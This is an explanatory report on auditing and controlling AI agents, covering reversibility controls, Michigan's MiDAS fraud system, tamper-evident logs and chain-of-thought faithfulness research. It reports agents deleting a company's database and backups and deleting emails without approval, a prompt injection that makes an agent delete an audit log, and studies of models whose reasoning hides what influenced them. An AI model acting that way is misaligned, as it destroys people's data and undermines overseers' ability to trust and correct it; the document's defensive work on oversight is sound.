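Since only about 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample seemed irreversible, an organisation can reserve its most expensive controls for a small share of what an agent does. One way to sort the actions is:

| How reversible | Example at the refund shop | Control | Weakness |
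|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Labelling a claim "urgent" | Let it run, and keep the old value | Someone still has to notice the error |
| Possible to undo for a limited time | Sending a payment that the shop can cancel until it leaves the bank | Delay it | Useless if noticing takes longer than the delay |
| Possible to undo singly, but expensive in bulk | Paying a refund the customer wasn't owed | Cap its volume | Errors below the cap continue |
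| Hard to undo, but possible to try out first | Rewriting every customer's record | Stage it: run it on a copy, then on a small group | The trial may not trigger the fault |
| Permanent | Emailing a customer's data to a stranger | Require approval | The reviewer may approve it anyway |

A delay shortens the time in the formula. If the shop holds every payment for 24 hours, and notices and stops a fault within seven hours, it can cancel all 2,900 bad payments before any money leaves. If it holds them for only four hours, about 1,250 payments, those approved in the first three hours, will already have gone. But a delay makes every customer wait, including the 99% whose claims the agent normally gets right.

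Knight's installation shows how staging can fail. The firm put the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the stock exchange programme it was for did not start until August 1. The fault therefore could not appear while only a few servers could do damage.

Human approval is practical if it covers few enough actions. If 80 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each needs four hours. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment were blocking far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so even 80 a day may be too many for one person.

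Sorting actions by how easily they can be reversed also requires knowing who bears the consequences. If a shop's system wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can reverse the decision by paying the customer a month later. But if she needed the money for rent and was evicted in the meantime, the payment doesn't undo the eviction, so the refusal was easy to reverse only for the shop.

### A backup within the agent's reach

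The same action can be reversible through one route and permanent through another. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, discovered this in April 2026 while using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, the agent deleted the company's live production database and the backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption, as reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

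PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file. The token let the agent delete a whole storage volume in a single call, without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane wrote that the most recent backup the company could recover by itself was three months old.

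The mistake should have stayed in a staging environment, a separate area for trying things out, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. But the token's permissions were so broad that the agent could reach the live system from there. Crane blamed the setup around the agent more than the agent's decision. As a customer who had lost his data, he had a reason to blame the host, Railway, but Railway's own account supports him on the main point. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway's system deleted the volume at once. Railway managed to recover the data, and now delays all deletions by 48 hours.

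A backup protects data only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. Moving PocketOS's backups to another volume would not have been enough if the same token could delete that volume too. Backups need a separate location and separate permissions that the agent cannot obtain. Anyone assessing a deployment should therefore look for every token the agent could find, including those forgotten in files, as well as those people deliberately gave it.

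Rollback (restoring a system to an earlier state) has other limits even when the agent can't reach the backups. If an agent corrupts one address a day, and the company takes 100 days to notice but keeps backups for only 30, every surviving copy contains errors. Restoring an old copy also erases the good work done since. Going back one day would erase the refund shop's record of 10,000 decisions. Restoring a database also can't take back the emails the agent sent or the money it paid out.

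### What Michigan's claimants needed in order to object

Knight's software did its damage within an hour, but Michigan's MiDAS program made wrongful fraud findings for 22 months. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those, or about 34,000. That is only about 50 a day, but they added up because nobody halted the process.

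The better-known error rate of 93% came from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended to commit fraud.

It is less clear how many findings the computer made alone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* records the agency's estimate that automatic adjudication potentially accounted for about 14.8% of the findings, which is hard to reconcile with 40,195 out of 62,784. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions, because staff could take part in any stage except producing the questionnaire sent to the claimant. The 44% error rate in cases with an investigator is much lower than 85%, but the two groups may have contained different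 kinds of cases, and staff who decided a case could be following the same if-then rules as the program.

According to the court, a contractor recommended the automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive. That reluctance had probably protected some innocent people.

The way MiDAS averaged wages could make an honest claimant look guilty. When an employer reported wages for a 13-week quarter without saying which weeks they belonged to, the program spread the total evenly. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would record her as earning $500 in every week, including the eight when she had no work.

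Claimants could not contest a finding unless they knew the agency suspected them. Those who had chosen electronic correspondence got a generic email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so many of the people it contacted had long since stopped claiming. The agency did not check whether old addresses were still valid, and it kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier mail had come back. If a claimant did not respond within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS treated the lack of a response as fraud.

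She also needed a way to explain herself. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. MiDAS could not determine what she had intended. If she chose "I needed the money" from the list of reasons, it found fraud even if she had answered "no" to the first question. It did the same if she said that someone else had filed her claim.

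After the finding, she needed the evidence and the reasons for it. The agency sent her two notices that had the same title and form number but did not refer to each other and often had different case numbers. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid her. In the other, it told her that her actions indicated she had intentionally misled it, but gave no reasons. Michigan's Auditor General put the failure to give claimants facts and reasons in its most serious category of finding, according to the court's summary of an April 2016 audit.

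She had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that she could appeal later if she had a good reason. Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline, so their legal right to contest it was of little use to them.

Appealing on time did not necessarily stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes Grant Bauserman, whom the agency billed for $19,910 in December 2014. Bauserman protested in time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. If a protest had automatically paused collection, Bauserman would have kept his refund while the agency reviewed its findings.

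According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state audit found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Open Minds presents this as a 92% error rate, which goes too far, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, an agency that loses that often has good reason to stop and investigate. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015, although it had begun growing before MiDAS launched.

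### From shutdown to settlement

The August 2015 shutdown came four months after claimants sued, but earlier findings still affected people afterward. Hyon Pak, a claimant in the federal case, had four findings against him from December 2014. By his account, he learned of them only in 2016, when the agency intercepted his federal tax refund. The agency eventually reversed the findings. After a system is suspended, somebody still has to stop the payments, letters and collections that its earlier decisions started.

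Reversing the effects took two more years. When the agency finished its review in August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Refunds did not cover all the harm. Patti Jo Cahoo, another claimant, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016 and listed the debt. In January 2017 the agency went to court to prevent the bankruptcy from cancelling the debt, and about a month later the agency's review overturned the fraud finding. The court record does not establish that the debt caused the bankruptcy, but if it did, returning a penalty would not repair the damage.

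In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state if they proved their allegations. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the $20 million settlement that followed covered about 3,000 people. That is an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. Most of the wrongly accused were not included. The State of Michigan explained that a 2019 ruling had limited the group to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015.

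In the separate federal case, the court refused to let claimants sue as one group, partly because their experiences differed. Some had received confusing notices and others none, and the amount of human involvement varied. Each claimant seeking damages had to show what had happened in her own case, even though MiDAS could process cases in bulk.

Fixing the fault required more than turning off the automation. Trained staff took over every fraud decision, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information, according to the State of Michigan's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). But the earlier investigators' error rate suggests that staff also needed better rules and information. In August 2017, two years after the shutdown, the agency was still reviewing the letters it sent to claimants and employers.

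## Keeping a record that an investigator can use

Michigan claimants who sought damages each had to show what had happened in their own case, often years after MiDAS decided it. Whether anyone can do that depends on what records the system's owner kept at the time.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system meets it if an auditor can work out whether it broke any rules and who answers for a breach. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. Even excellent auditors may learn little from a system that is not auditable, because they can't recover details that nobody recorded.

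Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true of accountability as they define it, but a shop could accept the blame for everything its agent does without keeping a log. It would then have to pay everyone who complained, because it couldn't tell valid complaints from invalid ones.

### Five conditions and one email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to that work, uses an invented case in which a firm's agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents to people. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address.

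Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a record has to meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Applied to the press email, they work like this:

| Condition | A log that fails it | What the investigator cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | "Email sent, 15:40", with no recipient or attachment | What left the firm, and who received it |
| Coverage of the whole run | Nothing about approvals, retries or blocked attempts | Whether the agent skipped approval, or somebody approved and the system failed to write it down |
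| Checkable policy | No policy version | Whether the email broke the rule in force on 6 March |
| Attributable responsibility | The agent that sent the email, but not the person or agent that asked for it | Who started the task |
| Intact evidence | Entries that staff can edit without leaving a trace | Whether the recipient in the log is the one the agent used |

Each condition can fail while the other four appear to hold. But if the evidence isn't intact, the investigator can't rely on anything else in the log.

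For recoverable actions, coverage and fidelity are measured separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of the necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. If a log lists all 10,000 of a day's refunds but keeps only two of the eight details needed for each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 25%. A vendor who promises that "every action is logged" is promising full coverage, but not that the log will keep the necessary details.

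Missing phases of a run are harder to measure, because a log with no approval entry looks the same whether the approval never happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that the system might write a marker at the start and end of each phase. An investigator who found "approval requested" with nothing after it would at least know where to look.

Their third condition covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a client, because somebody has to read the attachment and judge whether it could. The log can still show that person which attachment to read.

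### The undecidable verdict

When the refund shop's log had no field for proof of purchase, one rule became undecidable, which means that a program checking it could find neither compliance nor a violation. One missing field can do the same to several rules at once. If the log doesn't show who approved a refund, the shop can't check any of these rules:

- A manager must approve every refund above $200.
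- Nobody may approve a refund to themselves.
- Trainees may not approve refunds.
- Nobody may approve more than 50 refunds a day.

If these are four of the shop's ten rules, the shop can check at most 60% of its rules. Logging ten million more events won't raise that figure unless the new entries record the approver.

The proof follows almost directly from Nian and colleagues' definition, under which a program can decide a rule only if every field the rule needs appears somewhere in the entries that bear on it. If one needed field is missing from all those entries, the rule is undecidable. Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result. The definition is stricter than some investigations require, since a $40 refund complies with the $200 rule whoever approved it. But if the approver's name is missing for a $300 refund, nothing else in the log can show whether the refund complied.

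Counting every undecidable case as a violation would be a mistake. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log doesn't refer to any approval for an email, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Somebody may well have approved the email. Zhao leaves the verdict undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing. Michigan's program, by contrast, treated a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire as fraud.

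Under the reverse policy, an undecidable verdict carries no penalty for the operator, so an operator who expects bad results does better by keeping poor records. Reporting the missing record as a separate failing reduces that incentive, but only if somebody penalises the failing.

Claims about many actions are easier to disprove than to prove. The firm in Zhao's case says a person approves every external email. For the press email, the agent's chat window logged that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server that stores approvals had none for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this one email shows that the firm broke its policy. To show that the firm followed the policy all month, an auditor would need a valid approval for every external email and evidence that the list of those emails was complete.

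The click in the chat window is weak evidence of approval because the agent's own software recorded it and because it doesn't show which recipient or attachment the user agreed to. Even a proper approval shows only that somebody approved, and that person may have misunderstood what they were approving.

### A log entry for one refund

An entry that satisfies most of the five conditions might look like this:

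| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,182; 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 | Puts events in order and exposes skipped numbers |
| Claim | R-55120, from the customer's web form | Shows who started the process |
| Action | Pay $300 to the card used for the order | Shows exactly what the agent did |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Helps find other claims that the same version settled |
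| Evidence | Receipt, digest 9f2c… | Identifies the receipt the agent relied on |
| Rule | Refund policy, version 14: above $200, proof of purchase and a manager's approval | Shows what the agent had to comply with |
| Earlier attempts | $340, blocked at 14:00:52 for exceeding the order price | Reveals retries |
| Approval | J. Ortiz, manager, 14:01:50, for this claim, up to $300 | Shows who agreed, and to what |
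| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 70431 | Confirms that the payment went through |
| Previous digest | 41ab… | Ties this entry to number 4,181 |
| Digest and signature | c07e…, signed by the logging service | Helps expose later changes |

A digest is a short code that a program calculates from a file or text, and it changes if the contents change. The shop can store the receipt's digest, keep the receipt elsewhere, and still prove later that nobody has swapped it.

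The company that develops the agent has to build most of this in, because the shop can't log a tool call that the software doesn't expose. The developer's logs should capture the agent's inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the output and the outcome. They should also capture how the agent broke down its task, which plans it rejected and what retrieved information influenced it, although logging a model's stated reasoning doesn't establish that the reasoning is true. Users also need a readable view of what the agent did for them.

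The shop has to configure the logging for refunds, protect the log and set up alerts on it. If agents from several companies handle a claim, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their logs consistent, for instance by making every agent record the same claim number.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable by including in each entry a digest of the one before. A toy version for a log of refunds calculates each entry's digest by tripling the previous digest, adding the refund in dollars, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous digest.

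| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 0 × 3 + 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $300 | 40 × 3 + 300 | 420 |
| 3 | $25 | 420 × 3 + 25 = 1,285 | 285 |

Suppose someone later changes the second refund to $200. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets digests of 320 for that entry and 985 for the next, but the log contains 420 and 285. The first mismatch is at the entry that was changed.

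Real systems run the full text of each entry through a standard function such as SHA-256, whose designers intended it to be impractical to find two texts with the same digest. The rule is:

digest of entry *n* = SHA-256(digest of entry *n* − 1, followed by the text of entry *n*)

The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS". A program verifies the log by recalculating every digest from there and reporting the first mismatch.

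Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can defeat this. After changing $300 to $200, they recalculate the later digests as 320 and 985, and the log is consistent again. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, adds that an attacker could delete the complete log or replace it with a new one. An attacker can also cut entries off the end, because a log with only the first two refunds still verifies.

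The usual remedy is to give an outsider the latest digest at regular intervals. If the outsider wrote down 285 last night, nobody can replace the log this morning with one that ends in 420 or 985 without being noticed. The time between handovers determines how much recent history someone could remove undetected. For the refund agent, hourly handovers would leave up to 417 decisions exposed, and daily ones up to 10,000. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a handover after every privileged action where the risk is high.

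A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the entry. The logging service signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without relying on the shop's systems. An intruder who edits the file without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries. But the shop has the key, so it could alter an entry and sign it again.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. A high level protects what the system wrote from later changes, but what it wrote may still be false.

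### False entries and missing ones

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that limit on a coding harness. A harness is the program that runs an agent's model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The researchers gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in the other 14, and the chain still verified every time.

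A log can be misleading even if nobody has altered it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the unmodified harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, tool calls were missing from the log, either for this reason or because an argument was rejected. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs were misleading.

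Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one plausible change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered them. The model they rated best flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

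A second record that the harness couldn't write to did work. Separate software logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two records, counting anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or a change. On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, while the check for omissions flagged 15 of those logs because SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls.

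The record of the model's traffic can also contain false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the traffic record contained the false pass. The record of processes still had the test's original failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 cases. All these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to other work.

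The refund shop's bank already keeps a separate record of payments. Suppose the agent's log lists 6,000 payments for a day and the bank lists 6,012. Matching the entries one by one would reveal at least twelve payments missing from the log, along with any logged payments that never went through.

Refusals are harder to check, because a refused claim leaves no payment in the bank's records. If the agent drops a claim without logging it, only the customer knows. The agent doesn't control the shop's website, so the shop could have the site number every claim as it arrives and email the number to the customer. An investigator could then look for claim numbers with no matching decision.

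Comparing the records doesn't always show who acted. In Zhao's case, the firm's mail system lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the second possibility.

### Making the action wait for the record

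A log can also lose entries when a computer crashes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a $450 refund. The control system allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the refund. When the database restarts, the hash chain still verifies, because only entries at its end are missing.

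To prevent this, the control system can wait until the record is on disk before it tells the agent to go ahead. Shaw tested a system built this way in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen databases and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, the log lost none of the decisions the system had returned. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the system no longer waited for the disk, and crashed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision, for a total of seven, but every chain still passed verification.

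Waiting for the record creates a smaller, opposite problem. The system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the requester, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the time limit. An entry that allows a refund therefore doesn't prove that the agent paid it, so the sample entry includes the bank's reference.

The operator also has to choose what happens when the system can't write a record. A system that "fails closed" refuses the action, and one that "fails open" lets it run and notes the gap. For the refund agent, failing closed during an hour's outage would delay about 417 claims, while failing open might pay them with no evidence of why. It seems sensible to fail closed for payments and open for labelling a claim "urgent", which anyone can undo. Buyers should check the setting, because the product Shaw tested fails open by default.

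### What recording costs

Shaw found that writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. On a laptop, the system still sustained about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation. That is roughly 5 million a day, compared with the 10,000 a day that the refund shop needs.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay added by a tool that checks each call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, because the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. However, the tool ran locally, and a checking service across the internet would add more delay. The paper's list of timed steps includes the checks but doesn't mention storing the record, so Shaw's figures are a better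 guide to the overhead of keeping a record that survives a crash.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. The tool wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. If the refund agent made one such call per claim and the same rate applied, staff would have 120 false alarms a day to review, or six hours of work at three minutes each. The operator can reduce false alarms by making an exception for a tool that often triggers the rule, but the exception also weakens the check.

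A log takes little storage if it contains digests instead of full documents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log. At ten events per claim, the refund shop would produce about 51 megabytes a day, or 19 gigabytes a year. The receipts and messages take far more space. If each claim came with a one-megabyte photo, a day's photos would take up 10 gigabytes.

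### How common such records are

Nian and colleagues support their case with a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. In 64%, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers reason that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

This evidence is only indirect, as they acknowledge. The scanner looked for security flaws, and the safety of a project's tools doesn't show how good its log is. The scanner also examined code without running it. Many of the 617 findings may be harmless. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined a different project, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because the project deliberately trusts its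 add-ons.

Dai and colleagues had an AI model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quote the lines that supported each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen and gave the other partial credit. People spot-checked some of the first model's other verdicts but not this one. The finding covers only what comes with the frameworks, and an operator can add a record kept outside the framework.

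Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" for buyers, on which a developer answers one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for AEGIS, the sixth answer is that the tool has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. Two members of the team also built AEGIS, and all the team's evidence comes from its own tools. The team hasn't yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

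### Recovering who wrote what without a log

Sometimes only the agents' output survives, for example because someone pasted it into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to identify which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores how well each key fits the words in the window, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

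With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It was much less successful at identifying which agent had caused a failure. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts, it identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the hidden signal. The same fault-finding methods were right in 33% to 54% of cases when the transcripts were intact.

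The method also works only if the agents' operators installed the keys beforehand and cooperated, and heavy rewriting erodes the signal. It would not help with a disputed refund, because a bank payment has no wording to carry a signal. No later analysis can identify an approver if the approval left no trace. Signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

### How long to keep records, and who should hold them

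A shop that deletes its logs too soon loses evidence before it knows the evidence is needed. The fault that wrongly refused one customer a day took an average of 100 days to find with a 1% sample. If the shop keeps entries for 30 days, there is a 74% chance that it will start deleting records of the fault before the auditor has seen a single case.

People can take even longer to learn that a decision harmed them. Hyon Pak, the Michigan claimant, learned in 2016 of findings from December 2014. European law requires logs from certain high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, a period that would have ended long before he found out. It would be safer to count the retention period from the day the person learns of the decision and to suspend deletion while a dispute is open.

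But long retention conflicts with privacy, since a full record of refunds contains names, addresses, purchases and perhaps private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave it unresolved. Recording less would partly resolve it. If the agent opens a customer's messages, the log can list which ones without copying them, and an auditor can still see that the agent read messages it didn't need. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who can read them and keeping only what an investigation requires.

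Removing an old entry from a hash chain breaks every later link. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, allows personal content to be deleted without breaking the chain. It stores the content in encrypted form and calculates the chain from digests of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. Investigators can still verify the chain and see that each decision was made and what its outcome was. But they can no longer check the erased evidence, such as whether the receipt for a $300 refund was genuine. The digest of something short, such as a phone number, can also reveal it, because anyone can calculate the digest of every possible number and look for a match. Including a random secret value when calculating the digest, and erasing that value along with the content,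 prevents this.

The agent should not be able to change the log. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an instruction hidden in customer feedback that makes an agent delete a database table called "audit_log". The PocketOS agent destroyed its company's backups because the token it found also gave access to them, and it could have destroyed a log kept in the same place. The shop should therefore keep the log on a separate system, with a permission that lets the agent's software add entries but not alter or delete them. In Dai and colleagues' strictest test, each agent ran in a closed-off network whose only exit passed through the logging software, and no connection bypassed it in 84 runs.

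This protects the log from the agent but not from the shop, which has its own reasons to remove an embarrassing entry. Dai and colleagues found that the company that supplied the model had already stored all 708 of the calls in one set of runs, and its copies matched the second record exactly. A shop can't count on every supplier to keep such copies, or to hand them over in a dispute.

If the shop sends the latest digest to an auditor or a public timestamping service every hour, it can no longer rewrite earlier entries without detection. The recipient learns nothing about the refunds or the customers. The shop still has to preserve the entries, since nobody can reconstruct a refund from its digest.

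## Explaining why the system acted as it did

Suppose the refund agent refuses a customer's $300 claim. A good log shows that it read her receipt, opened version 14 of the refund policy and issued a refusal, but not why it refused. The agent may have refused because the receipt was blurred, because it misread the purchase date, or because her name looks foreign, and any of these reasons could leave the same log entries.

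The shop could look for the reason in five places:

| Explanation | What it establishes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule or instruction | What the agent should have followed | Little, if the shop keeps every version | The agent may have ignored the rule or lost it |
| The inputs | What could have influenced the decision | Storage, and some of the customer's privacy | It doesn't single out the input that mattered |
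| The model's stated reasoning | What the model wrote on the way to its decision | Little, if the supplier provides it | It may leave out what changed the answer |
| Replay with one input changed | Whether that input affects the decision | Many runs on a working copy of the system | It tests only inputs that somebody thinks to change |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Which parts of the model contributed to the output | Specialists, and access to the model itself | The result is hard to turn into a reason the customer could dispute |

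### The rule and the inputs

When ordinary code makes a decision, the rule in the code explains it. A Michigan claimant who knew that MiDAS treated silence as fraud could challenge that rule. An agent's policy is only text that the model reads along with everything else, so finding the policy in the log doesn't show that the model followed it. The shop can have ordinary code enforce its most important rules, such as a payment limit, so that it knows they were applied.

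Sometimes a change of instructions explains the behaviour. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said that a modified system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A dated history of the prompt would quickly reveal such a change.

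An instruction can also disappear during a task. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. In February 2026 it started deleting emails anyway. According to Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit the model's limits. The shortened version left out her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue and does not treat it as established. If she is right, an investigator who read only her original message would wrongly conclude that the agent still had the instruction and disregarded it. The shop therefore needs to keep the text the model received at each step, including any shortened versions.

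Even a complete set of inputs shows only what could have affected the system's action. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that in one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the figure is little evidence of a weakness in how agents handle such responses.

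### The hint test

An agent's stated reasoning might read "the receipt is too blurred to verify, so I should refuse". Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. They can't observe that directly, so they plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
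2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is D".
3. If the model switches to D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score covers only the answers that switched. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the model scores 25%.

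Claude 3.7 Sonnet got that score in the best-known test from 2025, by Chen and colleagues, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Young reports these results and adds that when models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young's own test covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 10,276 answers that hints had changed. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those answers, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by kind of hint. It was 79.4% for information from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

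DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8% in Young's test does not show progress since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and the scoring was more generous. The scoring method alone can change the score considerably. For the professor hint, a judge model that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint gave a score of 53.9%, while a method that first accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%.

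The test has other weaknesses. Some answers would have changed even without the hint, and an explanation that mentions the professor may still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning. The test also uses exam questions, so its results may not apply to refund claims.

The most practical result for the shop is that models acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword search found mentions of it in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. The refusal letter a customer receives is a final answer, so the shop should also keep the reasoning behind it.

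### Influences that arrive through tools

The usual hint test puts the hint in the user's message, but a refund agent gets most of its information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters on 15 open-weight models. They asked the models for views on questions such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's own leanings. They put the same evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

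When a model's answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such decisions less often when the evidence of the user's leanings came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. These records were also less common when a model had to infer the leanings from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

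The refund agent would learn a customer's name and order history through tools, and those records would contain no explicit instruction to treat the customer with suspicion. If Gema and colleagues' results carry over, the agent's stated reasoning is least reliable for the kind of influence that a customer alleging bias would want to uncover.

Stated reasoning may also be getting less useful as models improve. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI also found that the model can do far more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

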